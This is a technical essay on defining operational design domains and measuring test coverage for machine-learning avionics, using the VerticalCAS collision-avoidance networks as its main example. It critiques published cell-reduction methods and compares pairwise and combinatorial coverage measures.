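Once the ODD has limits, engineers can classify each data point by where it falls. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out a classification scheme that feeds into the draft standard ED-324. The scheme uses the same names as EASA's glossary, but it defines edge and corner cases by the limits of the parameter ranges, whereas EASA defines them by rarity. Correct data in the interior of the domain are nominal. In an edge case, exactly one parameter is at its minimum or maximum, and the paper's examples of corner cases have two parameters at a limit. An engineer can find these edge and corner cases from the ranges alone, without knowing how often they occur.

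One example is a learned function for use during take-off. The constituent's ODD covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train a model, so the model's ODD starts at 0 feet, and the constituent needs another way to handle altitudes below that.

| Data point | For the model | For the whole constituent |
|---|---|---|
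| Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Corner case |
| Mach 0 at 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case, as no runway is that high | The same |
| Mach 0.5 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier, until heavy cargo aircraft use the system and the range has to grow |
| Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft | Inlier | Inlier |
| Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air | Novelty | Novelty |

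A test at −1,300 feet therefore counts towards coverage of the constituent's ODD but not the model's, so a coverage report has to state which ODD it used.

The warm-air case is a novelty because the ODD has no parameter for temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at the same true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day, and the model responds as if conditions were different. In the example, the model treats Mach 0.3 as 0.225, which is 25% lower. Weather could not explain a difference that large, since air 30°C warmer than usual would lower the Mach number by about 5%. A realistic error would be smaller and harder to notice.

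### A parameter that nobody listed

If the pilot's reaction time is left out of the parameters, the coverage figure will not show the omission, as with altitude error. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 8 seconds from closest approach, and VerticalCAS advises a climb. A pilot who responds at once and climbs at 1,500 feet a minute gains 200 feet (ignoring the time the aircraft takes to start climbing), which is enough to avoid a near collision. A pilot who takes 5 seconds to respond gains only 75 feet, which is too little to avoid one.

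The two encounters have the same values for all five VerticalCAS inputs when the system gives its advice, so they fall in the same cell, and either one covers it. Narrower bins would not separate them. DLR's data came from simulations in which software followed the advisories automatically, so more runs of the same kind would fill more cells without including a slow pilot.

Engineers have to look for omissions in other ways, such as starting from possible failures. Werner and colleagues recommend tracing the signal from the outside world to the model and using the safety assessment methods in the aviation standard ARP4761A to find where inputs could be invalid. Kaakai and colleagues divide parameters into three groups that serve as a simple checklist: environmental, operational, and system health, the last of which includes failed sensors and damaged parts. The five VerticalCAS inputs are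 all operational, so an engineer using the checklist would have to consider whether any environmental or system health parameters are missing.

The DLR team identified GPS error as a possible parameter but set it to "none" because GPS is accurate and large errors have uncommon causes such as solar storms. Jamming can also cause large errors, and testing against rare conditions matters most for systems meant to prevent rare accidents. Fixing a parameter at one value gives the same cell count as omitting it, but listing it is still better because a reviewer can see the assumption and challenge it.

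Operational data can also reveal omissions from the ODD. In Kaakai and colleagues' scheme, developers analyse outliers from service to see whether the ODD should have included them, as with the cargo aircraft that take off faster than Mach 0.4. Novelties are harder to find because they look like ordinary data. An in-flight input monitor may miss them, since it can check only the parameters it has. Sometimes the only sign of a novelty is an output outside its expected range.

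EASA also expects an expert review under DA-07, which works better when reviewers have something to compare. Werner and colleagues compared their 16-entry ODD for HCAS with a six-entry ODD that the MLEAP project had written for a similar system. The shorter list did not specify the type of aircraft, so helicopter data would have fitted it, and it omitted how fast one's own aircraft can turn. A longer list may also have gaps. For example, the 16 entries for VerticalCAS omit the previous advisory, which is one of the system's inputs.

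*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based landing, raises the more basic objection that engineers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain. This objection is strongest for camera images, where many relevant conditions are hard to list, and weaker for VerticalCAS, whose inputs are a few numbers. Most of the omissions described here concern the equipment and people around the network, which engineers already have methods for examining.

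### Deriving the domain from data

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead derive the ODD from recorded data. They argue that experts often describe complex systems incompletely because the interactions between parameters are almost impossible to write down in advance.

Their method places a smooth bump αᵢ on each recorded state. The bump has a height of 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The bumps combine as

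α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

and a new state x is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. The team sets the threshold using data it has held back, so that the ODD should exclude no more than a chosen share of genuine states (10% in the VerticalCAS trial).

This method can represent dependencies and gaps that a table of ranges misses. In one VerticalCAS experiment, the team removed a region from the data. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the remaining data, accepted 55% of the points in the removed region. The new method accepted 4%, and less than 1% after the team supplied examples of states to exclude.

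The method is less good at recovering the full extent of the ODD. The team used 622,110 recorded VerticalCAS states and compared the result with the known ranges. Over 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the validation points that were inside, because the recorded encounters did not cover large parts of the domain. Christensen and colleagues also point out that the result reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. The method also cannot supply a parameter that nobody recorded.

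Using the same data to draw the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) and to measure coverage would be circular, since regions without data would drop out of the ODD instead of appearing as gaps. Werner and colleagues found it unclear whether EASA allows an ODD based on collected data, and derived theirs from the system's requirements instead. It is safer to use the data-driven approach to check the experts' list, and Christensen and colleagues present it as support for expert work.

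### How the stated range changes the result

DLR has published three different pairs of ranges for relative altitude and time in VerticalCAS. The table divides each pair into bins of 30 feet and 1 second, counting an incomplete last bin as a whole one.

| Source | Relative altitude | Time | Altitude bins | Time bins | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stefani and colleagues, on completeness | ±1,500 ft | 0 to 60 s | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
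| Stefani and colleagues, on distributions | ±2,800 ft | 0 to 40 s | 187 | 40 | 7,480 |
| Werner and colleagues | ±10,000 ft | 0 to 60 s | 667 | 60 | 40,020 |

A test set with one point in each of the 6,000 combinations would cover 100% of the ±1,500-foot domain. The same tests would cover about 53% of the ±2,800-foot domain and 15% of the ±10,000-foot domain. A test set that fully covered the ±2,800-foot domain would cover about 67% of the ±1,500-foot domain, because it would contain no points beyond 40 seconds.

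The range also affects simpler measures. In their paper on distributions, Stefani and colleagues report that the simulated altitudes span 93% of the stated range, while the times span 375%, partly because the recordings continue after the aircraft have passed each other. Against ranges of ±1,500 feet and 60 seconds, the same data would span about 174% and 250%. The team attributes the different ranges to different scenario settings and says it aimed to demonstrate a process. That is reasonable for research, but an applicant would have to justify its choice of range.

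Without the 1,500-foot cap, the DLR team's formula gives a limit of about 2,233 feet at 40 seconds, so for a level intruder the ±2,800-foot domain contains every encounter within its time range that could become a near collision. At 60 seconds the limit is 3,300 feet, well beyond ±1,500. For example, an aircraft 2,000 feet below a level intruder and climbing at 3,200 feet a minute will reach the intruder's height in 37.5 seconds. That encounter starts outside the ±1,500-foot domain and enters it with about 28 seconds left. The narrower range is defensible only if that is enough time for the system to advise and the pilot to respond.

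*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a system with 14 flight parameters whose ODD may shrink to exclude regions where the model performs badly or where there is too little data. Removing either kind of region can raise the coverage ratio without any new tests. The system therefore has to mark its output as invalid whenever the inputs leave the ODD, and the rest of the aircraft has to operate without the estimate.

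## Dividing the domain into a finite set of cells

Once an applicant has settled the parameters and their ranges, it must divide them into few enough cells for a test campaign to cover. In their paper on completeness, Stefani and colleagues at DLR propose that engineers first group parameters that describe similar conditions, then work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, use those dependencies to rule out combinations, and finally choose the bin widths. For VerticalCAS, this procedure reduced the number of cells from 55,296,000 to 76,416, but nearly all of the reduction came from two simplifications that do not fit the way VerticalCAS works.

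### Grouping parameters

As an example of grouping, the DLR team combines the type and intensity of precipitation into one parameter. This can remove many cells, because each precipitation value is paired with every combination of the other parameters. Four types and five intensities make 20 combinations, so replacing them with a single scale of, say, six steps would shrink the whole grid by 70%. However, one step may contain conditions that affect the system differently. Heavy rain and heavy snow could share the top step, but only snow covers the runway markings that a landing aid might use. Stefani and colleagues recommend checking a grouping with a sensitivity analysis, or by temporarily splitting the grouped ranges again to see whether new safety-critical behaviour appears.

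They grouped none of the parameters in VerticalCAS, which has only five. Replacing the two vertical rates with their difference would shrink the grid to a sixteenth of its size, with 64 bins instead of 32 × 32, but it would also combine encounters in which the same advisory has different effects. For example, the difference is the same when an aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet a minute towards a level intruder as when it flies level below an intruder descending at 1,500 feet a minute. The advisory "do not climb" would stop the first pair from closing but do nothing for the second.

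### Physical and statistical dependencies

Some dependencies are deterministic, meaning that they follow from physics and engineers can write them as a formula. Others are statistical (the DLR team calls them stochastic), and engineers can only estimate them from data. For instance, rain and poor visibility tend to occur together, but no formula gives one from the other. A physical law can rule out a combination, while a statistical pattern can only show that it is rare.

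Engineers can easily mistake a pattern in normal operations for a fixed limit. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft well apart, so recorded traffic contains few encounters between aircraft close together at the same height. Turning that pattern into a constraint would exclude the encounters that a collision-avoidance system is for.

In VerticalCAS, the team identified two relevant dependencies, both deterministic, and turned each into a constraint. The first is the altitude envelope described earlier. Its limit grows from 100 feet at closest approach to about 633 feet with 10 seconds left and 1,487 feet with 26 seconds left. At slightly more than 26 seconds, the limit reaches 1,500 feet, the edge of the ODD, and the constraint excludes nothing at longer times.

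The second constraint removes diverging encounters, which the team treats as non-critical. In these encounters, one's own aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing, so the vertical gap is growing.

### Choosing bin widths by criticality

Engineers define the bins last, so that they divide only the part of the domain that remains after the constraints are applied. Stefani and colleagues base bin width on criticality, meaning how much a region of a parameter's range influences the safety of the advice. More critical regions should have narrower bins. They suggest, for example, that time might need finer bins at larger values, because advice that leaves time to react is far more useful than advice given a fraction of a second before a collision.

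The demonstration, however, assumed constant criticality and used equal bins for each variable. The bins are 30 feet wide for relative altitude (slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320), 200 feet per minute for vertical rate, and 1 second for time.

Other work on VerticalCAS supports different widths. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), which introduced the version DLR started from, divides the input space into 653,600 cells for a mathematical safety analysis. Its altitude intervals are narrower near zero separation, where errors matter most, and wider elsewhere to save computing time. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) describes another version, which gives the same advice when less than 6 seconds remain as it would at 6 seconds.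 One-second bins below 6 seconds would therefore separate encounters that this version treats as identical.

Equal bins can also put very different outcomes in the same cell. Consider the cell in which a level intruder is 990 to 1,020 feet above, one's own aircraft is climbing at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a minute, and 59 to 60 seconds remain. Starting 1,000 feet below with 60 seconds left, an aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet a minute reaches the intruder's height, while one climbing at 1,200 passes 200 feet above. Only the first is a near collision, but testing either one would cover the cell.

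The 30-foot altitude bins are therefore misleadingly precise at long times, because the vertical-rate bins leave the outcome uncertain by up to 200 feet. Reducing that uncertainty to 30 feet would take 214 rate bins, each 30 feet a minute wide, instead of 32. With 5 seconds left, the existing rate bins leave an uncertainty of only about 17 feet. Fine rate bins are thus useful mainly at long times, but a simple grid has to use the same rate bins at every time.

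Criticality ratings can also be self-reinforcing. If experts consider a region harmless, they give it wide bins, which need few tests, and those few tests are unlikely to reveal a mistake in the rating. Using narrow bins everywhere avoids this, but halving the bin widths for all four numerical parameters in VerticalCAS would multiply the number of cells by 16, to about 885 million.

### From 55 million cells to 76,416

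The full grid has 100 altitude bins, 32 bins for each vertical rate, 60 time bins and nine previous advisories. The DLR team then reduced it as follows.

| Step | Cells left | Share removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid, 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 | 55,296,000 | |
| Treat all nine previous advisories as one | 6,144,000 | 88.9% |
| Fix the intruder's vertical rate | 192,000 | 96.9% |
| Apply the altitude envelope | 152,832 | 20.4% |
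| Remove diverging encounters | 76,416 | 50% |

On a plot of relative altitude against time, the envelope cuts off two triangles, one for intruders above and one for intruders below. Each is 1,400 feet high and 26.25 seconds long, so together they cover 36,750 of the plot's 180,000 foot-seconds, or 20.4%. The last constraint removes half of what remains because, at any altitude, half of the vertical-rate bins take the aircraft away from the intruder.

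Stefani and colleagues report a reduction of about 60%, from 192,000 cells to 76,416. This reduction, a factor of about 2.5, comes from the two constraints alone. The two earlier simplifications had already divided the count by 288.

The team says that its reduction is conservative, removing only cells that are provably infeasible or non-critical, and that it loses no safety-relevant combination. The altitude envelope comes closest to meeting that standard. If the two aircraft start outside the envelope, the intruder stays level, and the other aircraft cannot climb or descend faster than 3,200 feet a minute, no advice or pilot action can bring them within 100 feet of each other.

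The only flaw is at the edge of the envelope. Testing each cell at its midpoint gives exactly the published total, but it drops some cells that lie partly inside the envelope. One of them covers relative altitudes from 600 to 630 feet with 9 to 10 seconds left. An aircraft 610 feet below the intruder, climbing at 3,200 feet a minute with 9.9 seconds left, would pass about 82 feet from it, a near collision. There are 1,088 such cells among converging encounters. Keeping them would raise the total to 77,504, a small increase that would make the envelope as conservative as the team intended.

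### Diverging encounters can still end in a collision

The rule on diverging encounters has a similar flaw, because it is based on the direction of movement and not the distance. Suppose a level intruder is 15 feet above one's own aircraft, which is descending at 100 feet a minute, 30 seconds before closest approach. The gap is growing but will reach only 65 feet. In 474 of the cells that the rule removes, calculated at their midpoints, the aircraft would end up within 100 feet of each other vertically even if both held their present vertical rates. This flaw is also easy to fix by calculating the vertical separation at closest approach and keeping every cell where it is below 100 feet.

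A harder problem is that either aircraft may change its vertical rate. Suppose an aircraft is 300 feet below a level intruder and descending at 600 feet a minute, 40 seconds before closest approach. The rule excludes this encounter. But if the aircraft descends for ten more seconds, to 400 feet below the intruder, and then climbs at 800 feet a minute, it reaches the intruder's height at closest approach.

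The intruder can also close the gap. Julian and Kochenderfer designed VerticalCAS for intruders that accelerate up or down at up to an eighth of g. Suppose a level intruder is 400 feet above an aircraft that is descending at 600 feet a minute, 20 seconds before they pass. At those rates they would pass 600 feet apart. If the intruder accelerates downwards at an eighth of g for 10 seconds and then holds its vertical rate, it descends about 600 feet by the time they pass, and the two aircraft meet.

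These encounters become converging ones before they become dangerous, and the converging cells are still on the list, but testing only those cells ignores the advice given before the aircraft start to converge. If the network advises a safely descending pilot to climb, that advice creates the conflict, and only a test in the diverging cell would catch the mistake at its source. The pilot's first reaction matters too. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), which uses networks based on VerticalCAS, allows for pilots who respond late and may still be accelerating in the opposite direction to the advice.

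VerticalCAS networks sometimes give advice that leads to a collision. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) analysed a published set of them mathematically. In one example, the system has advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet a minute. The network then advises a descent, which leads to a near collision 6 seconds later. An applicant would do better to keep diverging encounters inside the envelope, perhaps with wider bins, than to remove them.

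### The previous advisory selects the network

Stefani and colleagues treat the nine possible values of the previous advisory as one because they analyse whether the advice suits the geometry of the encounter, which the previous advisory does not describe. In VerticalCAS, however, the previous advisory does more than keep the advice consistent. Julian and Kochenderfer trained a separate neural network for each value, and the previous advisory determines which of the nine runs.

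When the nine values share one bin, a single test covers the cell, whichever network produced the advice. A test set could therefore cover all 76,416 cells using only encounters in which no advisory was active, without ever running eight of the nine networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a later DLR paper (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), describes the same nine-network design and adds that the previous advisory rules out some of the next ones. For instance, the system is not allowed to advise a climb immediately after a strong descent.

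The nine networks differ in safety. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them for level intruders, leaving out the one for "clear of conflict", which means that no advisory is active. They proved that the two networks that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe. The other six could give advice leading to an avoidable near collision, and the number of separate input regions where this happened ranged from 5,259 to 49,428. A tester who ran only the two safe networks would find none of these failures.

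The previous advisory also matters when pilots are slow to respond. Julian and Kochenderfer found that a 3-second delay made many near collisions possible. When a pilot followed an older advisory and crossed the intruder's altitude, the system could reverse its advice, and then reverse it again. Limiting the system to one reversal removed the near collisions. If testers leave the previous advisory out when defining cells, they cannot tell a first advisory from a reversal, so they could fill every cell without testing any reversals.

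One reason for caution here is that the DLR procedure applies to parameters with a natural order, such as altitude, and Stefani and colleagues say that purely categorical ones need separate treatment. The previous advisory is categorical, but it is simple to count because each value can have its own bin. Restoring all nine values would raise the total from 76,416 to 687,744 cells. Restoring the diverging encounters too would raise it to about 1.4 million, a more defensible figure for level intruders.

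### Fixing the intruder in level flight

The DLR team fixed the intruder's vertical rate because the intruder flew level in the team's scenarios. Earlier researchers made the same assumption for convenience. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) left climbing and descending intruders to future work. Julian and Kochenderfer removed the intruder's vertical rate from their networks' inputs because their safety analysis covered only level intruders, although intruders could manoeuvre in the model behind the networks.

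Whether the simplification harms coverage therefore depends on the network. If a network does not take the intruder's vertical rate as an input, varying that rate would not change its immediate advice, though it could change whether the advice is safe. The networks in the later DLR paper do take the rate as an input, and DLR's ODD for VerticalCAS gives it a range of ±3,200 feet a minute. If every test has a level intruder, nearly all of that range remains untested.

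The assumption also affects the altitude envelope, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge. If both aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 feet a minute, the vertical gap can close twice as fast, and the limit with 10 seconds left rises from 633 feet to 1,167. Two aircraft 1,000 feet apart at that moment could then collide, but the published envelope excludes them. The claim that no safety-relevant combination is lost can therefore hold only for level intruders.

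Teuber and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters. When they tried intruders that were climbing or descending, they found unsafe advice even from the two networks they had proved safe for intruders in level flight. The search was not exhaustive, so it does not show how common the failures are, but one counterexample is enough to show that a proof for level intruders does not extend to climbing or descending ones.

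Undoing both simplifications and widening the envelope gives the VerticalCAS grid about 50 million cells, or about 25 million if the applicant still removes diverging encounters. Christensen and colleagues have already tested on a similar scale, comparing their networks with the original lookup tables at every point of a grid, about 36.5 million points across the nine networks. Simulating a whole encounter takes longer than evaluating a network once, but each simulation passes through many cells as time runs down. At 1,000 simulations a second, 50 million would take about 14 hours.

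VerticalCAS is small enough to test without the simplifications that caused most of the problems. Stefani and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, kept small so that readers can follow the method. The method is meant for domains with many more parameters, where some simplification is unavoidable and mistakes of this kind would be harder to spot.

### What statistical models can and cannot remove

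VerticalCAS needed no statistical model, since the team could write both of its dependencies as formulas. A larger domain may include wind, visibility and traffic density, which are related only statistically. One tool for such cases is the copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes how variables move together, separate from how each varies by itself. For *d* variables with cumulative distributions F₁ to F_d, the joint distribution is

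F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

where C is the copula. A vine copula builds C from *d*(*d* − 1)/2 copulas of two variables each, some of them conditional on other variables. This lets different pairs have different patterns. Two parameters might be almost unrelated on ordinary days, for example, but tend to reach extreme values together.

Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation*, used vine copulas to estimate how often aircraft run off the end of a runway. Their model has 12 factors, including headwind, landing mass and how soon braking starts, so it needs 66 two-variable copulas. Because overruns are very rare, the team used subset simulation, which reaches a small probability through a series of larger ones:

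1. Simulate 10,000 landings and keep the 10% that stop with the least runway to spare.
2. Generate 10,000 new landings from those, all at least as close to an overrun, and again keep the worst 10%.
3. Repeat until enough landings overrun the runway. An event with a probability of one in a million takes about six reductions of this kind.

Including the dependencies between factors raised the estimated probability of an overrun. Höhndorf and colleagues suggest this is because when one factor is extreme, another is more likely to be extreme too. They could not confirm that the higher estimate was more accurate, because nobody knows the true probability.

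Höhndorf and others (2024) apply the same methods together to verify AI systems. According to Stefani and colleagues, they prune implausible or unlikely combinations to concentrate on realistic ones. The copula, however, only gives each cell a probability, which may be tiny but is usually above zero, so it does not prune cells by itself. Fitting a copula to a grid of 192,000 cells leaves all 192,000 in place, each with a weight.

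The number of cells falls only if someone chooses a probability threshold and, with the certification authority's agreement, drops the cells below it. Stefani and colleagues say that if every cell must be tested, however unlikely, the statistical model does not directly improve the coverage figure. It can still help an applicant decide which cells to test first.

Dropping every cell with a probability below one in a million could also exclude up to 19% of all encounters across 192,000 cells, even though each one is rare. Narrower bins make this worse, because each cell then holds less probability and more cells fall below the threshold. Limiting the total probability removed would be safer, though the probability estimates are least reliable for rare combinations, where there are few data to fit.

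Modelling the dependence between conditions can also justify keeping cells. If two conditions each occur once in a thousand flights and are independent, they coincide once in a million flights. If one makes the other a hundred times more likely, they coincide once in ten thousand. An applicant who assumed independence might therefore have dropped a combination that a busy airline would encounter regularly.

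### Splitting the domain into micro-ODDs

Another approach is to divide the domain into smaller ones, called micro-ODDs, and deal with them one at a time. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) proposed this for self-driving cars in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. The safe distance behind another car is far longer on an icy hill than on a flat, dry road, so a single worst-case rule would make the car impractical. If each micro-ODD is strictly bounded, engineers can try to prove that the car is safe within it. It remains uncertain whether the car has correctly identified which micro-ODD it is in.

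Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, applied the idea to a shunting locomotive in a simulated Munich rail yard. They limited the tests to sunny weather, around midday, and one short journey, which they split into four sections with increasingly complicated track layouts. To avoid listing every possible obstacle, they used cubes with edges from 0.5 metres, the smallest object the system must recognise, to 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon. With eight variations of the scenarios and seven sizes (including no cube at all), they needed only 56 test runs.

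Those runs exposed several faults. The software detected small cubes reliably but missed the largest ones. It sometimes stopped for obstacles on a neighbouring track because its digital map was too coarse in the curves. On an empty track, the locomotive failed to stop at its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

Schäfer and Cichon argue that a list of specific obstacles can never be complete, and that generic shapes could avoid this problem when dealing with licensing authorities. They suggest aerospace as one possible application. The missed cubes support part of their case, because a tester who tried only the smallest required object would have seen no fault. It is less clear that cubes can stand in for all obstacles, because a cable or a person has a very different shape and a laser scanner may register far fewer points from either than from a cube of the same height.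 The experiment covered only one route in good weather, so it does not show how many micro-ODDs a whole rail yard would need.

Dividing a domain into parts lets each part have its own parameters and bin widths, and lets an applicant start with a simple part. It does not reduce the total number of cells, since the parts still add up to the whole. VerticalCAS already divides naturally into nine parts, one for each network.

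The DLR team's level-flight grid could also serve as a micro-ODD if the applicant states the restriction. The applicant could test all nine networks against level intruders, using the 1.4 million cells calculated above, and add other intruders later. Until then, the system would have to detect when an intruder was no longer level and stop relying on the networks. An intruder can start to descend 15 seconds before closest approach, which leaves very little time to switch to another source of advice.

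## Calculating how much of the domain has been covered

The DLR team's constraints left 76,416 cells of the VerticalCAS domain to test. The team's 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%.

### The coverage ratio

Stefani and colleagues calculate coverage as

r_cov = |B_covered| / |B_required|

where B_required is the set of cells left after the constraints, B_covered contains those of them that hold at least one data point from an executed scenario, and the bars mean "number of cells in". They treat coverage as sufficient only if r_cov = 1. One point in a cell counts as much as ten thousand.

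A threshold below 1 can allow important cells to stay empty. Only 1,248 of the 76,416 required cells have less than 5 seconds left, because the altitude envelope is narrow at short times. A test set could miss all of them and still cover 98.4% of the required cells. An applicant who proposes a threshold of 95% or 99% should therefore also state which cells may stay empty, and why.

Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that because the strict criterion counts all cells equally, testers may spend much of their effort on conditions that hardly ever occur. They contrast this criterion with a scheme by Cotroneo and colleagues (2016), which samples inputs according to how often users are expected to need them. That scheme suits estimating reliability in normal use, but it would produce few near-collisions.

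### What 1.97 million rows reached

Before applying the constraints, the team found data in 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. The dataset had enough rows to cover nearly all of the grid, but they were not varied enough. If the 1.97 million rows had been drawn independently and uniformly at random across the grid, only about seven cells would have been empty, and half as many rows would have left about 1,100 empty.

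The number of rows overstates coverage partly because consecutive rows come from the same flight. Suppose two aircraft fly level, 100 feet apart vertically, for the last minute before closest approach. The relative altitude and vertical rate stay in the same bins while the time counts down in one-second bins, so the encounter passes through 60 cells. A simulator that records ten times a second produces 600 rows for those cells. A second run with the same geometry adds another 600 rows and no new cells.

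The flights also resembled each other. In their paper on distributions, which analyses a VerticalCAS data set of the same size, Stefani and colleagues explain that the simulated trajectories began about 55 seconds before closest approach, and that software started to carry out the system's advice about 30 seconds before it. The relative altitudes are mostly within 500 feet, which covers 34 of the 100 altitude bins. After the manoeuvre, the aircraft settled at rates that reflect five kinds of advice, from a strong climb to a strong descent. Five rates, 34 altitude bins and 60 time bins make 10,200 cells, or 5.3% of the grid. Such scenarios can therefore fill only a small part of the grid, although 5.3% is not a strict limit because an aircraft passes through other rates while it changes from one to another.

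Rows recorded after the aircraft had passed each other lie outside the domain and fill no cells. The team had not designed the scenarios to demonstrate coverage and expected a low figure.

Coverage fell from 3.36% to 2.62% because the constraints removed 60% of all cells but 69% of the covered ones. In the simulations, an avoidance manoeuvre that takes an aircraft away from the intruder's altitude makes the encounter a diverging one, so much of the data from the last 30 seconds of each flight probably fell in the excluded cells, which would explain the greater loss of covered cells.

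A system that works well also keeps aircraft out of the most dangerous cells. Few encounters that start 55 seconds out will still have the aircraft 50 feet apart and closing with 3 seconds left, since VerticalCAS is meant to prevent that. Running more encounters from start to finish would fill these cells very slowly, so testers have to start some simulations in the middle of the emergency.

### The effect of bin width

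Doubling every bin width halves the number of bins for each parameter, so the unconstrained grid shrinks from 100 × 60 × 32 to 50 × 30 × 16, or 24,000 cells, an eighth of the original number. The number of required cells also falls to an eighth, from 76,416 to 9,552, if engineers again apply the constraints at each cell's midpoint.

The same data then produce a coverage ratio that is at least as high. Each wide cell contains eight narrow ones and counts as covered if any of them contains a point. Coverage would stay at 3.36% if the 6,455 covered cells were packed tightly into about 807 wide cells, and would rise to 26.9% if no two of them shared a wide cell. The true figure is somewhere in between, and an applicant could obtain it without running any new tests. The applicant should therefore fix the bin widths before looking at the data.

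### Cheaper measures and what they miss

Counting every cell becomes unmanageable with many parameters, so engineers have proposed measures that need fewer tests or no cells. The table shows these measures applied to the unconstrained VerticalCAS grid of altitude, time and own vertical rate.

| Measure | Fewest tests that can score 100% | What can remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| Every bin of each parameter separately | 100 | Nearly all combinations |
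| Every pair of bins | 6,000 | Most combinations of three values |
| Every cell | 192,000 | Differences within a cell |
| 30 points in every cell | 5,760,000 | Finer differences within a cell |
| Convex hull | 8 | The whole interior |
| Spheres around the samples | Depends on the radius | Differences within a sphere |
| Kernel density | Depends on the smoothing and the threshold | Gaps narrower than the smoothing |

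The easiest method is to check one parameter at a time. Each test fills one altitude bin, one time bin and one rate bin, so 100 tests can fill all 192 bins in the grid. This method finds values that nobody has tried. With 100 bins per parameter, Stefani and colleagues found bin coverage of 100% for time, 89.65% for relative altitude and 64.35% for own vertical rate. (The decimals are odd, since a simple count of 100 bins can give only whole percentages.) The low figure for vertical rate correctly reflects missing climb and descent rates.

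The other two figures are high, but they don't show that the data cover the domain well. Even if the data contained every combination of the bins they reached, they would cover only 58% of all combinations, the product of the three figures. Counting the combinations actually present gave a coverage of 3.36%. The two analyses use different ranges and bins, so the comparison is approximate, but differences in binning could hardly explain so large a gap.

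### Pairs and larger combinations

Pairwise coverage of this grid requires testing 11,120 pairs of bins: 100 × 60 = 6,000 for altitude and time, 3,200 for altitude and vertical rate, and 1,920 for time and vertical rate. Each test covers only one altitude–time pair, so testers need at least 6,000 tests.

Six thousand are also enough. With the bins of each parameter numbered from zero, the tests combine each altitude bin *i* with each time bin *j*, and use the vertical-rate bin whose number is the remainder when *i* + *j* is divided by 32. This pairs each altitude bin with all 32 vertical-rate bins as *j* varies, and each time bin with all 32 as *i* varies.

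Those 6,000 tests have 100% pairwise coverage but reach only 3.1% of the cells, fewer than the DLR team's simulations did. Suppose an intruder is flying level 500 feet above the aircraft with 20 seconds left. If the aircraft climbs at a steady rate, only the three bins between 1,200 and 1,800 feet a minute lead to a near collision. The pairwise tests include only one of the 32 vertical-rate bins at that altitude and time, so they will probably miss all three.

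Testers can instead require combinations of three or more values. With all five VerticalCAS inputs and the full set of bins, the number of combinations grows as follows.

| Values combined | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,280 | At least 6,000 |
| 3 | 703,216 | At least 192,000 |
| 4 | 11,074,560 | At least 6,144,000 |
| 5 | 55,296,000 | 55,296,000 |

The argument for testing combinations of only some parameters at a time rests on records of past failures. *Autonomous Systems*, a publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops tools for this kind of testing, says research has shown that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors. Testing every combination of five to seven factors can therefore provide high assurance, according to the publication. It gives the example of a fatal crash of a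 car in autonomous mode that involved a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. A pairwise test set could have contained all six pairs of those factors without combining all four in one test.

For VerticalCAS, the NIST rule doesn't reduce the number of tests, because a combination of five values is already a complete cell. It helps with larger domains. A domain with twenty parameters and ten bins per parameter has 10²⁰ cells, far more than any test campaign could cover, but only 19,000 pairs of values. Each test covers 190 of those pairs, so a few hundred well-chosen tests can cover them all.

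The rule is less useful for continuous parameters, because it limits how many factors a failure involves but not how narrow the failing range is. A network might give bad advice only when three inputs each fall within a band much narrower than a bin. Testing every three-way combination of bins would then cover the right cell but could still miss the fault.

Some experimental evidence from automated driving supports combinatorial testing. NIST quotes a comparison by Klück and colleagues (2023) in which tests of three-way combinations found all the listed types of fault. Random testing and a search-based method, which looks for failures by adapting earlier tests, both revealed some faulty behaviour but did not find every type in every experiment.

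An applicant with existing data can also measure what share of the combinations the data contains. Kuhn (2024) gives a small example with four yes/no variables. These form six pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, for a total of 24. The tests contain 19 of the 24, or 79%. Two pairs have all four combinations, three have three, and one has only two. This breakdown is more useful than the average. The same breakdown for VerticalCAS would suit EASA's item on pairs of parameters in LM-16 and show an engineer where to add tests.

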